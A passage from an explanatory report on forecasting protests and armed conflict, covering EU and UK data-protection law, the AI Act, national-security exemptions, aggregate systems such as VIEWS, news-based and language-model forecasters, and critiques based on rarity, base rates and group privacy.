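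The crisis office could probably run the tool under a specific law if it removed account names as the data arrived, kept only district totals and tested whether those totals improved the forecast. A version that built profiles of frequent protesters would be very hard to defend under the same rules.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment to Article 4 of the GDPR would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. This might have helped the crisis office argue that coded posts from its contractor fell outside the GDPR. EU regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski,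 warned that the amendment would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states rejected that change. Their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White. But Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026) reports that they want the law to treat training AI models on personal data as a legitimate interest, which would remove the need for consent. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, objects that this would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company. Such a rule could help a contractor train a protest classifier on old posts, but it would not by itself help the crisis office, since public authorities may not rely on legitimate interests for their tasks.

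None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament has not adopted a position. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed to the privacy provisions. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December 2026 that talks in Parliament had paused because of divisions within the EPP, its largest group. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

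### Police forecasts and the AI Act

If the police ran the same tool to prevent violence, they would come under the Law Enforcement Directive, which EU countries have written into national law. The directive also requires a legal basis, a defined purpose and limits on the amount of data. Police may process data about political opinions only where strictly necessary. They must also distinguish, as far as possible, between data about suspects, convicted offenders, victims and other people. A tool that collects every post about a city makes no such distinction, and almost all the people whose posts it collects belong in the last group. Lynskey points out that the directive omits some of the GDPR's safeguards against automated decisions.

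The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the simplifications that Parliament approved in June 2026 keep the Act's main provisions.

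Lynskey describes two systems outside the EU that help to show where the limits lie. Police in Chicago analysed the networks of people they had arrested to compile a "heat list" of those likely to be involved in serious crime, then sent them warning letters. A list that ranked people by their contacts alone would be close to what the Act prohibits. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, used by Durham police in England, is harder to classify. Of the 34 inputs it used to predict reoffending, 29 concerned the suspect's criminal history. That history is verifiable, but the tool used it to predict future crimes, not to establish who had committed a past one.

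The ban does not apply to most unrest forecasting, because it covers only predictions of the risk that a person will commit a crime. It does not cover a forecast that a riot will break out in a district, or that a named person will join a lawful march. A tool that predicts who will protest could still violate the GDPR or the police directive. The AI Act also exempts systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

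### The German judgment of 2023

German constitutional law limits what police may do with data they already hold. In 2018 the state of Hesse gave its police new powers to use data-analysis software, and the civil-rights group GFF filed a constitutional complaint (*Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*). On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the data-analysis provisions in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

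According to the headnotes of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), such analysis interferes with the rights of "anyone whose personal data is used in such processing". The police therefore cannot argue that they collected the data lawfully years ago and are merely looking at them again. This also undercuts a common defence of bulk analysis, that software reading a record does not intrude on anyone until a human sees the result. In Britain, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), writing for the Alan Turing Institute, also examine automated analysis as a source of intrusion.

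The seriousness of the interference depends on the data and the method. The DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data-protection authorities, stresses the type and amount of data and the kind of analysis that the law allows. It addresses the intelligence services as well as the police. For the more serious forms of analysis, the police need an "identifiable danger", according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023).

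That condition is hard for forecasters of unrest to meet. An early warning is most valuable before a specific danger exists, and the further ahead a forecast looks, the less likely anyone is to be able to identify such a danger. A German police force could meet the condition the day before a march if it had evidence that a group was bringing weapons, but it could hardly do so for a forecast of general unrest six months ahead. However, because the standard depends on the data and method, a law that allowed only limited data and only forecasts of places should need less justification than one that let officers search for people.

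### Exemptions for defence and national security

The agencies most interested in these forecasts are often exempt from the rules above. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law. Zwanenburg, a Dutch specialist in military law, concludes that the GDPR therefore does not cover military operations. The Netherlands has applied the GDPR to them through national legislation, so its ministry's higher privacy threshold is partly a political choice.

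Human rights law still applies, but its reach abroad is uncertain. The European Convention on Human Rights protects people "within the jurisdiction" of a state, which usually means that the state controls the territory or the person. A Dutch unit that reads the posts of people in Mali has neither kind of control over most of them. Zwanenburg notes that the European Court of Human Rights has also considered where an interference with privacy takes effect, which might favour people whose data the state analyses at home. Convention 108+, an updated Council of Europe treaty on data protection that he expected to enter into force soon, permits exceptions for defence and national security only if they have a basis in law, and it requires independent and effective supervision.

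*Scope and key definitions*, guidance from the UK's data regulator, the ICO, says that the country's intelligence services must follow Part 4 of the Data Protection Act rather than the UK version of the GDPR or the police rules. When the Act was still a bill, Privacy International (2017) objected that the certificates exempting agencies from data-protection principles on grounds of national security had no time limit and that people had no means of challenging them.

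Privacy International returned to the subject on 3 November 2026 with *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. The report found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to process vast amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. It concluded that UK agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", because governments exempt intelligence agencies from many rules even when they regulate AI.

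Privacy International worked from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, and it is suitably cautious about what the agencies do. Its evidence for secrecy is stronger than its evidence for any particular use. The phrase "few guardrails" is debatable, since Part 4 imposes some duties and the agencies need warrants for many of their powers. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check how well those controls work for forecasting, or whether the forecasts are accurate enough to be necessary.

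Governments have serious reasons for the exemptions. The GDPR entitles people to know what data an organisation holds about them, and a foreign spy could use that right to find out whether an agency was watching them. Agencies also argue that they cannot name the threats they are looking for in advance. RUSI, a British defence research institute, found that AI can identify connections in large datasets that human analysts would miss, but also called for continuing review of the effects on privacy.

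In 2023, UK spy agencies also complained that limits on training AI with large sets of personal data were "burdensome" and lobbied to relax them, according to a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training* (2023). Parliament partly met their request in 2024 by creating lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, which may well include collections of public posts.

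The need for secrecy justifies some limits on data-protection rights, but not a full exemption. Article 23 of the GDPR already lets governments restrict particular rights, including the right to see one's data, where necessary and proportionate for national security or defence. An agency could refuse to tell a spy what it knows about them and still have to show an independent judge that it needs the posts of 300,000 people. The argument that threats are unknown in advance is harder to answer, because requiring a defined purpose can stop an agency from looking in the right place.

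An exempt agency may also depend on companies that are not exempt. In 2020, in a case that Privacy International brought, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to hand data to its intelligence services. It also held that the law does not allow the general and indiscriminate transfer of traffic and location data, even for national security.

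## The case that events, places and totals are enough

The crisis office runs into data-protection law because it collects people's posts. If it forecast protests from food prices, the calendar and the dates of past protests, it would face far fewer legal questions. Many researchers who forecast conflict work this way, partly for legal reasons but also because they think totals for a place contain most of what anyone can know in advance about how its population will behave.

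Proponents argue that forecasts of events, places and totals give users what they need. An aid agency that wants to store grain before a war needs to know the region, the month and roughly how many people will flee. A list of likely fighters would not help it decide where to store the grain. The causes of unrest also tend to be public. Fighting often continues where there was fighting last month and spreads to neighbouring districts, and a doubling of the price of bread affects everyone who buys it.

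Event records also go back further than most records about individuals. Deng and Ning list two large collections of conflict events that now cover most of the world, one starting in 1989 and the other in 1997. Archives of social media posts are more recent and describe only the people who post. New civil conflicts are rare, so a model may learn more about them from thirty years of crude records than from three years of detailed ones.

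### A forecast from two numbers

Suppose a ministry wants the probability that violent unrest will break out in a district next month. It knows how many protests and clashes the district had last month and whether food prices jumped. A model with invented coefficients could combine the two like this:

log-odds = −4 + 0.6 · ln(1 + events last month) + 1.2 if food prices jumped

The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The ministry converts log-odds *L* back into a probability by calculating 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᴸ). For a district with seven events and a price jump, *L* is −4 + 0.6 × 2.08 + 1.2, or −1.55, which gives a probability of about 17 percent. With no events and no price jump, *L* is −4 and the probability is about 2 percent.

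| | No price jump | Price jump |
|---|---|---|
| No events last month | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Seven events last month | 6.0% | 17.5% |

The price jump multiplies the odds by 3.3, whatever happened last month. Because of the logarithm, each extra event adds less than the one before. Going from no events to seven multiplies the odds by 3.5, but going from seven to fifteen multiplies them by only 1.5. A real model would have far more than two inputs, though they could all still be facts about the district, and a computer would choose the coefficients that best fit past months.

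### How VIEWS works

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), one of the best-known public systems of this kind. According to PRIO, VIEWS issues forecasts every month for up to three years ahead.

VIEWS forecasts how many people will die each month in armed conflicts that involve a government. It takes its definition of these conflicts and its death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Hegre (2023) explains in *Building and improving VIEWS, a political violence early-warning system* that the two sides must be fighting over government or territory, and the fighting must cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Uppsala's researchers release provisional counts every month and final ones every year.

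The system makes one set of forecasts for whole countries and another for squares about 55 kilometres wide, of which 13,110 cover Africa and the Middle East. For each country or square, it gathers event data, such as deaths there in earlier months, and structural data, such as population, natural resources and climate. The country data also include literacy, employment and infant mortality.

VIEWS then trains several models to predict later deaths from these inputs. The models use different algorithms or inputs, so one may rely on past violence and another on political institutions. VIEWS combines their forecasts because some of their errors cancel out. If two models have the same error variance *v*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of *v*(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are independent,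 but removes only a tenth of it if the correlation is 0.8. Conflict models tend to make similar errors because most of them rely heavily on the same record of past deaths.

A forecast that gives only the expected number of deaths can hide a serious risk. An 80 percent chance of one death and a 20 percent chance of two gives an expected 1.2 deaths, but so does a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 99 percent chance of none. An aid agency would want to prepare for the second situation. In a peaceful place, the most likely number of deaths is almost always zero, so a forecast that gives only the most likely number will rarely warn of a new war.

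*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, by researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich and a colleague, shows how a model can forecast the whole range of possible death tolls instead. One part of the model estimates the probability that anyone will die in a given square and month. Another part, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die if anyone does. The forecast consists of 1,000 possible outcomes. If the chance of any deaths is 12 percent, 880 of the outcomes are zero and the other 120 come from the second part. If ten of those 120 exceed 100 deaths, the forecast gives a 1 percent chance of more than 100 deaths. The researchers train a separate model for each month they forecast, from three to fourteen months after the last available data.

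PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to the fund paying to extend VIEWS to humanitarian needs, states that the project uses only public information and "does not handle personal information". That is plausible for the forecasting itself, though the people who compile its event data still handle names in news reports.

PRIO says that the British, German and Canadian governments already use VIEWS for internal planning. Because of political sensitivities, it rarely learns how they use it, so it cannot show that a forecast changed a decision. In 2024 Canada's defence department and armed forces started their own competition to forecast conflict deaths from public data, with VIEWS as a technical partner. They evidently think that public data are worth testing for military purposes, though they may still use other sources.

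### The 2023–24 prediction challenge

In an earlier VIEWS competition, researchers had to forecast changes in the number of deaths, and most models did worse than a baseline that always predicted no change. In the next competition, entrants had to forecast the full range of possible death tolls. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams submitted forecasts in June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

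The entries ranged from simple summaries of past deaths to neural networks. One team grouped squares by the armed organisations fighting there, and another used topics in the news. No entry's summary mentions data about private individuals.

The organisers compared the entries with several baselines. One predicted no deaths anywhere, and another repeated the last observed value. A third, called conflictology, used a place's death tolls over the previous twelve months as its range of forecasts. The organisers added conflictology on the scoring committee's advice after the challenge began, so they did not count it in the official scoring.

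Conflictology was very hard to beat. According to PRIO, it led the rankings for both countries and grid squares in February 2025, with none of the 24 entries ahead of it. The Munich team's models were among the closest challengers for grid squares. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* reports that they later ranked first among all the entries at that level, but this ranking does not show whether they also overtook conflictology.

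The same paper gives a full comparison with the baselines for the six earlier years. Below are the continuous ranked probability scores (lower is better) for the team's main model and the best simple baseline each year.

| Year | Main model | Best baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1443 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1068 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1230 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9279 | 0.4% |
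| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1311 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2234 | 3.9% |

The model had the best score every year, but by small margins. In 2018 and 2023, a forecast of no deaths anywhere scored almost as well as the best baseline. This is partly because more than 99 percent of the monthly observations are zero, and almost any forecast gets most of those right. A few very deadly months also dominate the average. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's score and the total number of deaths was 0.99998, so the yearly score mostly reflects how many people died. The researchers concluded from simulations that such small margins probably reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality. Their models were also clearly ahead in a comparison limited to countries that had some violence that year.

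The forecasts were better at predicting where people would die than when. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows that place is also hard to forecast precisely, using the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023 as an example. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares reached that level, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. ShapeFinder, a rival model that looks for similar sequences of deaths in the past, flagged eight. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. The paper presents ShapeFinder and uses this example to introduce it, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better in general.

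Supporters of aggregate data can take the challenge as evidence that the record of past deaths in a place already contains most of the available information about future deaths there. Someone who favours data about individuals could reply that conflictology did so well because every team lacked the information that matters, such as what commanders were planning. The challenge cannot settle this, because no team tried adding such information.

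### Why new conflicts are harder to forecast

Conflictology forecasts no deaths in any place that has been peaceful for a year, so it cannot warn of a new war there. More complex models also predict new wars poorly, and the ministry's invented formula shows why. Suppose it covers 1,000 districts. Last month, 20 of them had seven events and a price jump, and the other 980 had neither. The formula gives 3.5 expected outbreaks in the 20 districts and 17.6 in the 980, because many small risks add up. If the ministry warns about only the 20, it will catch about one outbreak in six. To catch the rest, it would have to warn about every district, and 98 percent of the extra warnings would be false.

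The probabilities in this example may be accurate, but the formula has no information that separates the 18 or so quiet districts where unrest will break out from the 962 where it won't. Past violence, the most useful input elsewhere, is zero in all of these districts. There are also few earlier outbreaks to learn from, and their causes vary.

A tool from the Water, Peace and Security partnership forecasts whether an area in Africa or Asia will have at least ten deaths from organised violence in the next twelve months, with separate scores for new and continuing conflicts. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a partner in the project, advertised "an 86% success rate" in its 2019 press release *Significant Risk of Water-Related Conflict*. That figure is the tool's recall, the share of conflicts in the test data that it correctly forecast. According to WRI's *Leveraging Water Data in a Machine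 Learning–Based Model for Forecasting Violent Conflict*, about half of the tool's conflict forecasts were false alarms.

The developers' own figures on the partnership's website, Water, Peace and Security, show how uneven that performance was.

| | Share of conflicts caught (recall) | Share of warnings that proved right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing conflicts | Over 90% | Over 99% |
| Emerging conflicts | About 60% | About 20% |
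| All conflicts | 86% | About 50% |

The 86 percent therefore depends largely on how many of the test conflicts were already under way. If the tool caught 95 percent of ongoing conflicts and 60 percent of emerging ones, about three quarters of the conflicts must have been ongoing to produce the 86 percent total. On new conflicts alone, the "success rate" would have been 60 percent, and four out of five warnings would have been wrong.

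The developers acknowledge this trade-off. They compare the tool to a medical screening test and would rather raise a false alarm than miss a war. A warning that is right one time in five can justify sending an analyst to investigate, but hardly justifies sending troops. But the developers measured these results themselves, and they assessed the original model on forecasts from only the first six months of 2018.

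WRI found that water-related variables were correlated with conflict but did not contribute significantly to the forecasts of the partnership's model. They became more important when the researchers looked only at emerging conflicts, where there is no recent violence and a model has to rely on other signs.

The partnership has since added a second model, which forecasts the number of violent events in each province over the next two months. Its average error was 44 percent smaller than the error of a baseline that repeated the previous value. Aggregate data work best for forecasting quantities like this one, because most violence in any two-month period happens where there was violence before.

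### Looking for early signs in the news

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call forecasting outbreaks in peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They address this by using newspapers, which report on tension before anyone dies. Since 2018 they have published several studies of the method, and they run a public forecasting site called ConflictForecast.

One forecasting method uses latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles, without being given the topics in advance. It might group "court", "judge" and "appeal" in one topic and "rebel", "troops" and "ceasefire" in another. It treats each article as a mixture of topics, such as 70 percent the first and 30 percent the second. Averaging over all the articles about a country in one month gives that country's share of each topic. A random forest, which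 averages the results of many decision trees, then identifies which changes in these shares tend to come before violence.

According to the preprint *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), the model that Mueller, Rauh and their colleagues entered in the challenge reduced more than six million news articles to 15 topics and combined these with conflict history. A country's news for a month thus becomes 15 numbers, and the forecast does not depend on tracking any person.

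In their 2018 study, Mueller and Rauh focused on how the topics in each country's news changed over time. A model that compares countries with one another can score well by always predicting conflict in the same violent places. Comparing a country with its own past can show when a peaceful one is becoming dangerous. Mueller and Rauh found that changes in topics helped to forecast when conflict would begin, including in countries that had been peaceful. The topics were useful partly because they included ordinary reporting on courts and trade, which reflects calming influences that a count of violent events leaves out.

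ConflictForecast was not among the leading entries that PRIO named in February 2025. This doesn't show that news is useless for forecasting the first outbreak of conflict in years, because the challenge scored average errors in death tolls, which gave large ongoing wars far more weight than a correct early warning about a small new one. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti provide better evidence that news helps. They found that headlines improved on a seasonal model for forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, although roadblocks are so common there that forecasting them is much easier than forecasting a first outbreak in years.

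News is also weak where early warning would be most valuable. If reporters cannot reach a district, or the government controls the press, news from there may look calm until the fighting starts.

### Raven Sentry

The US Army tried this kind of forecasting during the war in Afghanistan. In 2019, as the United States was withdrawing troops and losing sources of intelligence as a result, a small group of intelligence officers began working with private engineers on Raven Sentry, a system to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul, described it in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

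The team trained the system on unclassified records of past attacks, some dating back to the Soviet occupation of the 1980s. They found that insurgents still attacked some of the same places at the same times of year. Attacks were also more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30 percent illuminated and there was no rain. The system scanned news reports, commercial satellite images and social media for warning signs, and analysts checked its results against other sources.

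Spahr reported that Raven Sentry was 70 percent accurate by October 2020, meaning that when it rated an attack as 80 to 90 percent likely, an attack followed about 70 percent of the time. This figure is the precision of its highest-probability warnings, and it shows that those probabilities were somewhat too high. Spahr considered the system about as accurate as human analysts but much faster. The Army stopped using it when US forces left in August 2021.

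The result is impressive for a small project that used unclassified data, but it does not include the system's recall, so readers cannot tell how many attacks came without a warning. It also has no baseline for comparison. The Taliban were attacking government centres frequently in late 2020, so an officer who named the ones attacked most often might also have been right much of the time. The Army measured the system's performance itself and has not released the forecasts for others to check.

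Raven Sentry is also an imperfect example of forecasting without personal data, because it used social media. Spahr's figures do not show how accurate it would have been with only the weather, the calendar and the record of past attacks.

### The EU asylum agency

The EU's asylum agency tried to anticipate migration by reading social media, and its researchers later worked on forecasts from aggregate data. In 2017 the agency, then called the European Asylum Support Office, began monitoring public pages and groups used by migrants. Staff who knew languages such as Arabic, Pashto and Tigrinya looked for news of routes and smugglers' prices, and for rumours about border policy. The agency sent weekly reports to EU countries and institutions.

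The agency argued that the reports described general trends and contained no personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's office replied that staff had to process personal data to write them, and that no law allowed the agency to do so. The office was also concerned that people would speak less freely if they knew officials were reading, and that the reports could harm migrants as a group even if they named nobody. It temporarily banned the reports in November 2019.

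Marcello Carammia, Stefano Iacus and Teddy Wilkin, a team with ties to the agency, later published a different method, as a preprint in 2020 and in *Scientific Reports* in 2022. They forecast how many people from each country of origin would apply for asylum in each EU country, up to four weeks ahead. Their inputs were events in the countries of origin, the popularity of Google searches there, the number of irregular crossings detected at the EU's borders, and the share of applications each destination country accepted.

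They fitted a separate model to each pair of countries and refitted it as new data arrived. The models used a form of regression that shrinks the influence of weak inputs and drops many of them, which helps when there are too many inputs for the number of past cases. The important inputs can also change over time, so a war might drive applications from a country one year and a new visa rule the next.

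Carammia and his colleagues reported high accuracy, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to plan reception centres without reading migrants' posts. But four weeks is a short horizon. Many of the people who will apply next month are already in or near Europe, and border agencies may have counted them. Forecasting six months ahead would be harder because it would mean anticipating decisions to leave home.

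Neither the agency nor the three researchers appear to have compared the two methods. The weekly reports would have been difficult to score, because they described what people were discussing and did not predict the number of applications. The agency could have counted, for example, how often people mentioned a particular route each week, and tested whether adding those counts reduced the statistical model's errors. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the agency's forecasts became worse after the ban forced it to work without social media monitoring.

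### Language models that read the news

Mueller and Rauh's method reduces a month of news to 15 numbers and loses most of the detail. A large language model can read the articles themselves. If asked whether a government will fall before March, it can search for recent reports, look up how often similar governments have fallen, weigh the arguments and state a probability.

In the *AIA Forecaster* of 2025, multiple copies of a language model search the news independently and produce separate forecasts. Another model examines where the forecasts disagree, searches for more information and reconciles them. A statistical correction then moves the result away from 50 percent, because language models tend to be too cautious. The system matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, on a public set of questions. On a harder set taken from busy prediction markets,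 it did worse than the market price, but the average of its forecasts and the price was more accurate than the price alone.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which maintains that public set of questions, published a comparison of language models and people. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model without such elaborate software scored 0.101. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Some of its questions closely resemble the forecasts that governments want, such as whether a country will record more protests or battles over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. But the overall scores also cover finance, sport and other subjects, so they do not measure how well a model forecasts unrest.

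Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for automated forecasters on geopolitics, science, health and other topics. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters still beat the best bots by a clear margin. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so that result may no longer hold. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 of the bots' developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. It concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the software around the model matters much more than the choice of model. This software controls, for example, what to search for and how to combine several attempts.

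A language model trained on text from 2025 may appear to forecast the result of a 2024 election because the result was in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but they then have to wait for enough events to happen. For outbreaks of war in peaceful countries, that could take years.

Supporters of aggregate data find these systems promising because they forecast political events from public information without building a file on anyone. The systems are less clearly free of personal data than VIEWS is, however. They search news that names politicians, activists and suspects, and their developers trained them on vast amounts of text by and about real people. An analyst who asks a model about unrest in a district can also ask it what a particular union leader will do next.

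## The case against these forecasts whatever data they use

Replacing private messages with death tolls and food prices removes many of the legal objections, but some critics would oppose the forecasts anyway. Some think forecasts of unrest are too unreliable to act on, even if a ministry obtained its data lawfully. Others think the forecasts do harm even when they are accurate and identify nobody, because governments and companies can use them against a district, an ethnic group or a protest movement. Answering one criticism does not answer the other. For example, proof that a model can forecast strikes would reassure a police chief who worries about wasted shifts but alarm a trade unionist.

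### Rare events, changing causes and poor records

In *Predicting armed conflict*, the political scientists Cederman and Weidmann (2017) compare political violence with other things that people try to predict, such as earthquakes. Cederman told the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen that researchers know violent conflict is more likely in a poor, undemocratic country with an excluded ethnic group than in a rich and equal democracy. But he said they are no better at predicting when and where a war will break out than seismologists are at predicting earthquakes. The two scholars are doubtful because wars are rare, their causes change, and the records are poor.

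Models that forecast war are hard to evaluate because wars are rare. If a model predicts six of the next ten new wars, its true recall could plausibly be between 26 and 88 percent. Narrowing that range would take many more wars, and by then the designers would probably have changed the model.

The causes of war change over time. Models base their forecasts on the conditions that preceded past wars, but those conditions may not matter in the same way in future. During the Cold War, American or Soviet money could keep a rebel movement going for years, but much of that funding ended around 1990. Cederman calls events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the election of Donald Trump "historical accidents". He accuses some researchers of hubris for believing they could reduce the course of wars to something like physical laws.

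Reporters miss deaths in places they cannot reach, and statistical offices in poor countries leave gaps in their data. Researchers who fill these gaps carelessly can overestimate how well their models predict. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* re-examined studies that reported near-perfect prediction of civil war with complex models. One error was to estimate missing values from the whole dataset, which leaked information about the test cases into the training data. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a much older method.

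Forecasting is still possible despite these difficulties, and Cederman and Weidmann themselves describe substantial progress. PRIO's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares forecasts that Håvard Hegre's team made in 2011 with events up to 2018, and concludes that the forecasts were reasonably accurate. They did better on major wars than on minor conflicts, and missed some broad regional shifts, as one would expect if causes change. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* draws a similar lesson from the earlier VIEWS contest. Some change in violence is predictable over a period of months, but there is probably a limit to how accurate any model can be.

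Much of these forecasts' success comes from the persistence of violence. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (Chadefaux and Schincariol, 2025) forecasts monthly deaths in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024. A model using only past deaths had an average error of 0.572 on a logarithmic scale. Adding income, population, type of government and ethnic diversity reduced the error to 0.571. A third model, meant to represent structural data, had an error 30 percent higher than the first, and even its most important input was the previous year's death toll.

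Chadefaux and Schincariol think that violence mostly responds to recent violence, through retaliation, repression and the time that armed groups need to regroup. They doubt that news, satellite images or social media will improve forecasts much, since reports often appear after the event and few people post from rural or authoritarian areas, but they did not test those sources. They also left out countries with fewer than 50 months of recorded deaths, so their result doesn't cover outbreaks in peaceful countries, which governments would most like to forecast.

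### A test that is 99 percent accurate

Rarity is a much bigger problem when the forecast is about individuals. Suppose 100 people in a country of ten million are planning attacks, and the security service has a test that flags 99 percent of attackers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 attackers, but also 1 percent of the other 9,999,900 people, which is 99,999 false alarms. Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If an officer needed a day to check each name, checking them all would keep about 450 officers busy for a year.

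The service could test the flagged people again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, the results would improve quickly.

| | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Two independent tests | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Three independent tests | 97 | 10 | 91% |

Real tests are rarely independent. If one test flags a journalist who covers extremism because of what she reads, others may flag her because of whom she calls and where she travels. Assuming 99 percent accuracy is also very optimistic. Researchers fell far short of that in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how individual children's lives would turn out.

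False alarms have consequences for the people they flag. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes a 22-year-old man who was on the Chicago police's "heat list", although he had no record of violence. He found out when an officer visited him unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

Supporters of forecasting reply that people can use a forecast to direct their attention without letting it determine what they do. An action that costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*, so the Water, Peace and Security tool's warnings of new conflicts can be useful even though most of them are wrong. Without a weak forecast, people may also rely on a worse one. According to *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events*, experts' predictions of geopolitical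 events have sometimes been no better than random guesses.

This reply is convincing for forecasts about places, but less so for forecasts about people. Nobody is harmed when an analyst reads a province's newspapers more closely, but a person whom officers investigate loses some privacy, and may lose a job if an employer hears of it. The cost *C* has to include the harm to the 99,999 innocent people, and a security service that counts only its own staff time will underestimate *C*.

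The reply also assumes that officials exercise judgement. Dencik, Hintz and Carey (2017), in *Prediction, pre-emption and limits to dissent*, interviewed five senior British police officers about using social media to police protests. They found that officers combined the software's results with other intelligence and their own professional judgement. That judgement could also bring existing biases into the decision. The sample was small, and the police withheld some information.

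### Harm to groups

A forecast can harm people without identifying any of them. Taylor (2016), in *Safety in Numbers?*, asks whether making individuals unidentifiable also protects the groups they belong to, and often it does not. A militia that wants to attack people from an ethnic minority needs to know which road they will take, and a count of phones moving along that road is enough. Scholars call a group's interest in not being singled out this way "group privacy".

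Anonymisation cannot prevent this harm, because the total itself can cause it. If only one community lives in a square 55 kilometres wide, a forecast of violence for that square is a forecast about that community. In a chapter of *Group Privacy* (edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), Kammourieh, Baar and colleagues warn that discrimination can happen without the group, or even the analysts, knowing. For example, an algorithm that sorts districts by how often people travel on certain days might separate one religion from another without any data on religion.

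Aid organisations use the term "demographically identifiable information" for data that reveal groups by characteristics such as ethnicity, age or religion. UNICEF (2020) points out that the same categories help agencies to deliver services. If they are deleted, a clinic cannot plan for a minority language because it does not know where people speak it. Privacy International's *Data for development* argues that the danger from such data is greater in countries with ethnic conflicts and weak legal safeguards. Many conflict forecasts cover these countries.

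In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Mühlhoff (2023) defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. His main example is a social network on which a minority of users state their sexual orientation. The company can train a model on those users and apply it to everyone else, including people who deliberately chose not to disclose theirs. Its ability to infer their orientation therefore depends on what other people have disclosed.

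Mühlhoff does not think accuracy makes these forecasts acceptable. Statistics may show that smokers are more likely to get cancer, but treating Alice as a future patient because she smokes is a guess about one person. He calls the step from population to person the "prediction gap". He also points out that the GDPR does not restrict the use of anonymised data or of models built from them. A security service could train a model on an anonymous survey of who joins protests, then use the model to score named residents. Each score would be personal data, but the survey and the model might not be. Mühlhoff wants affected groups, as well as individuals, to have rights over such models.

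His concept fits the scoring of residents well, but it is harder to apply to VIEWS forecasts. An estimate that 40 people will die in a province next month contains no personal information in the usual sense. And if any unequal treatment of a group counts, sending food early to a district whose residents were never told about the forecast would also be wrong by his definition. The objection has to be about treatment that makes people worse off, and whether that happens depends on what the recipient does with the forecast.

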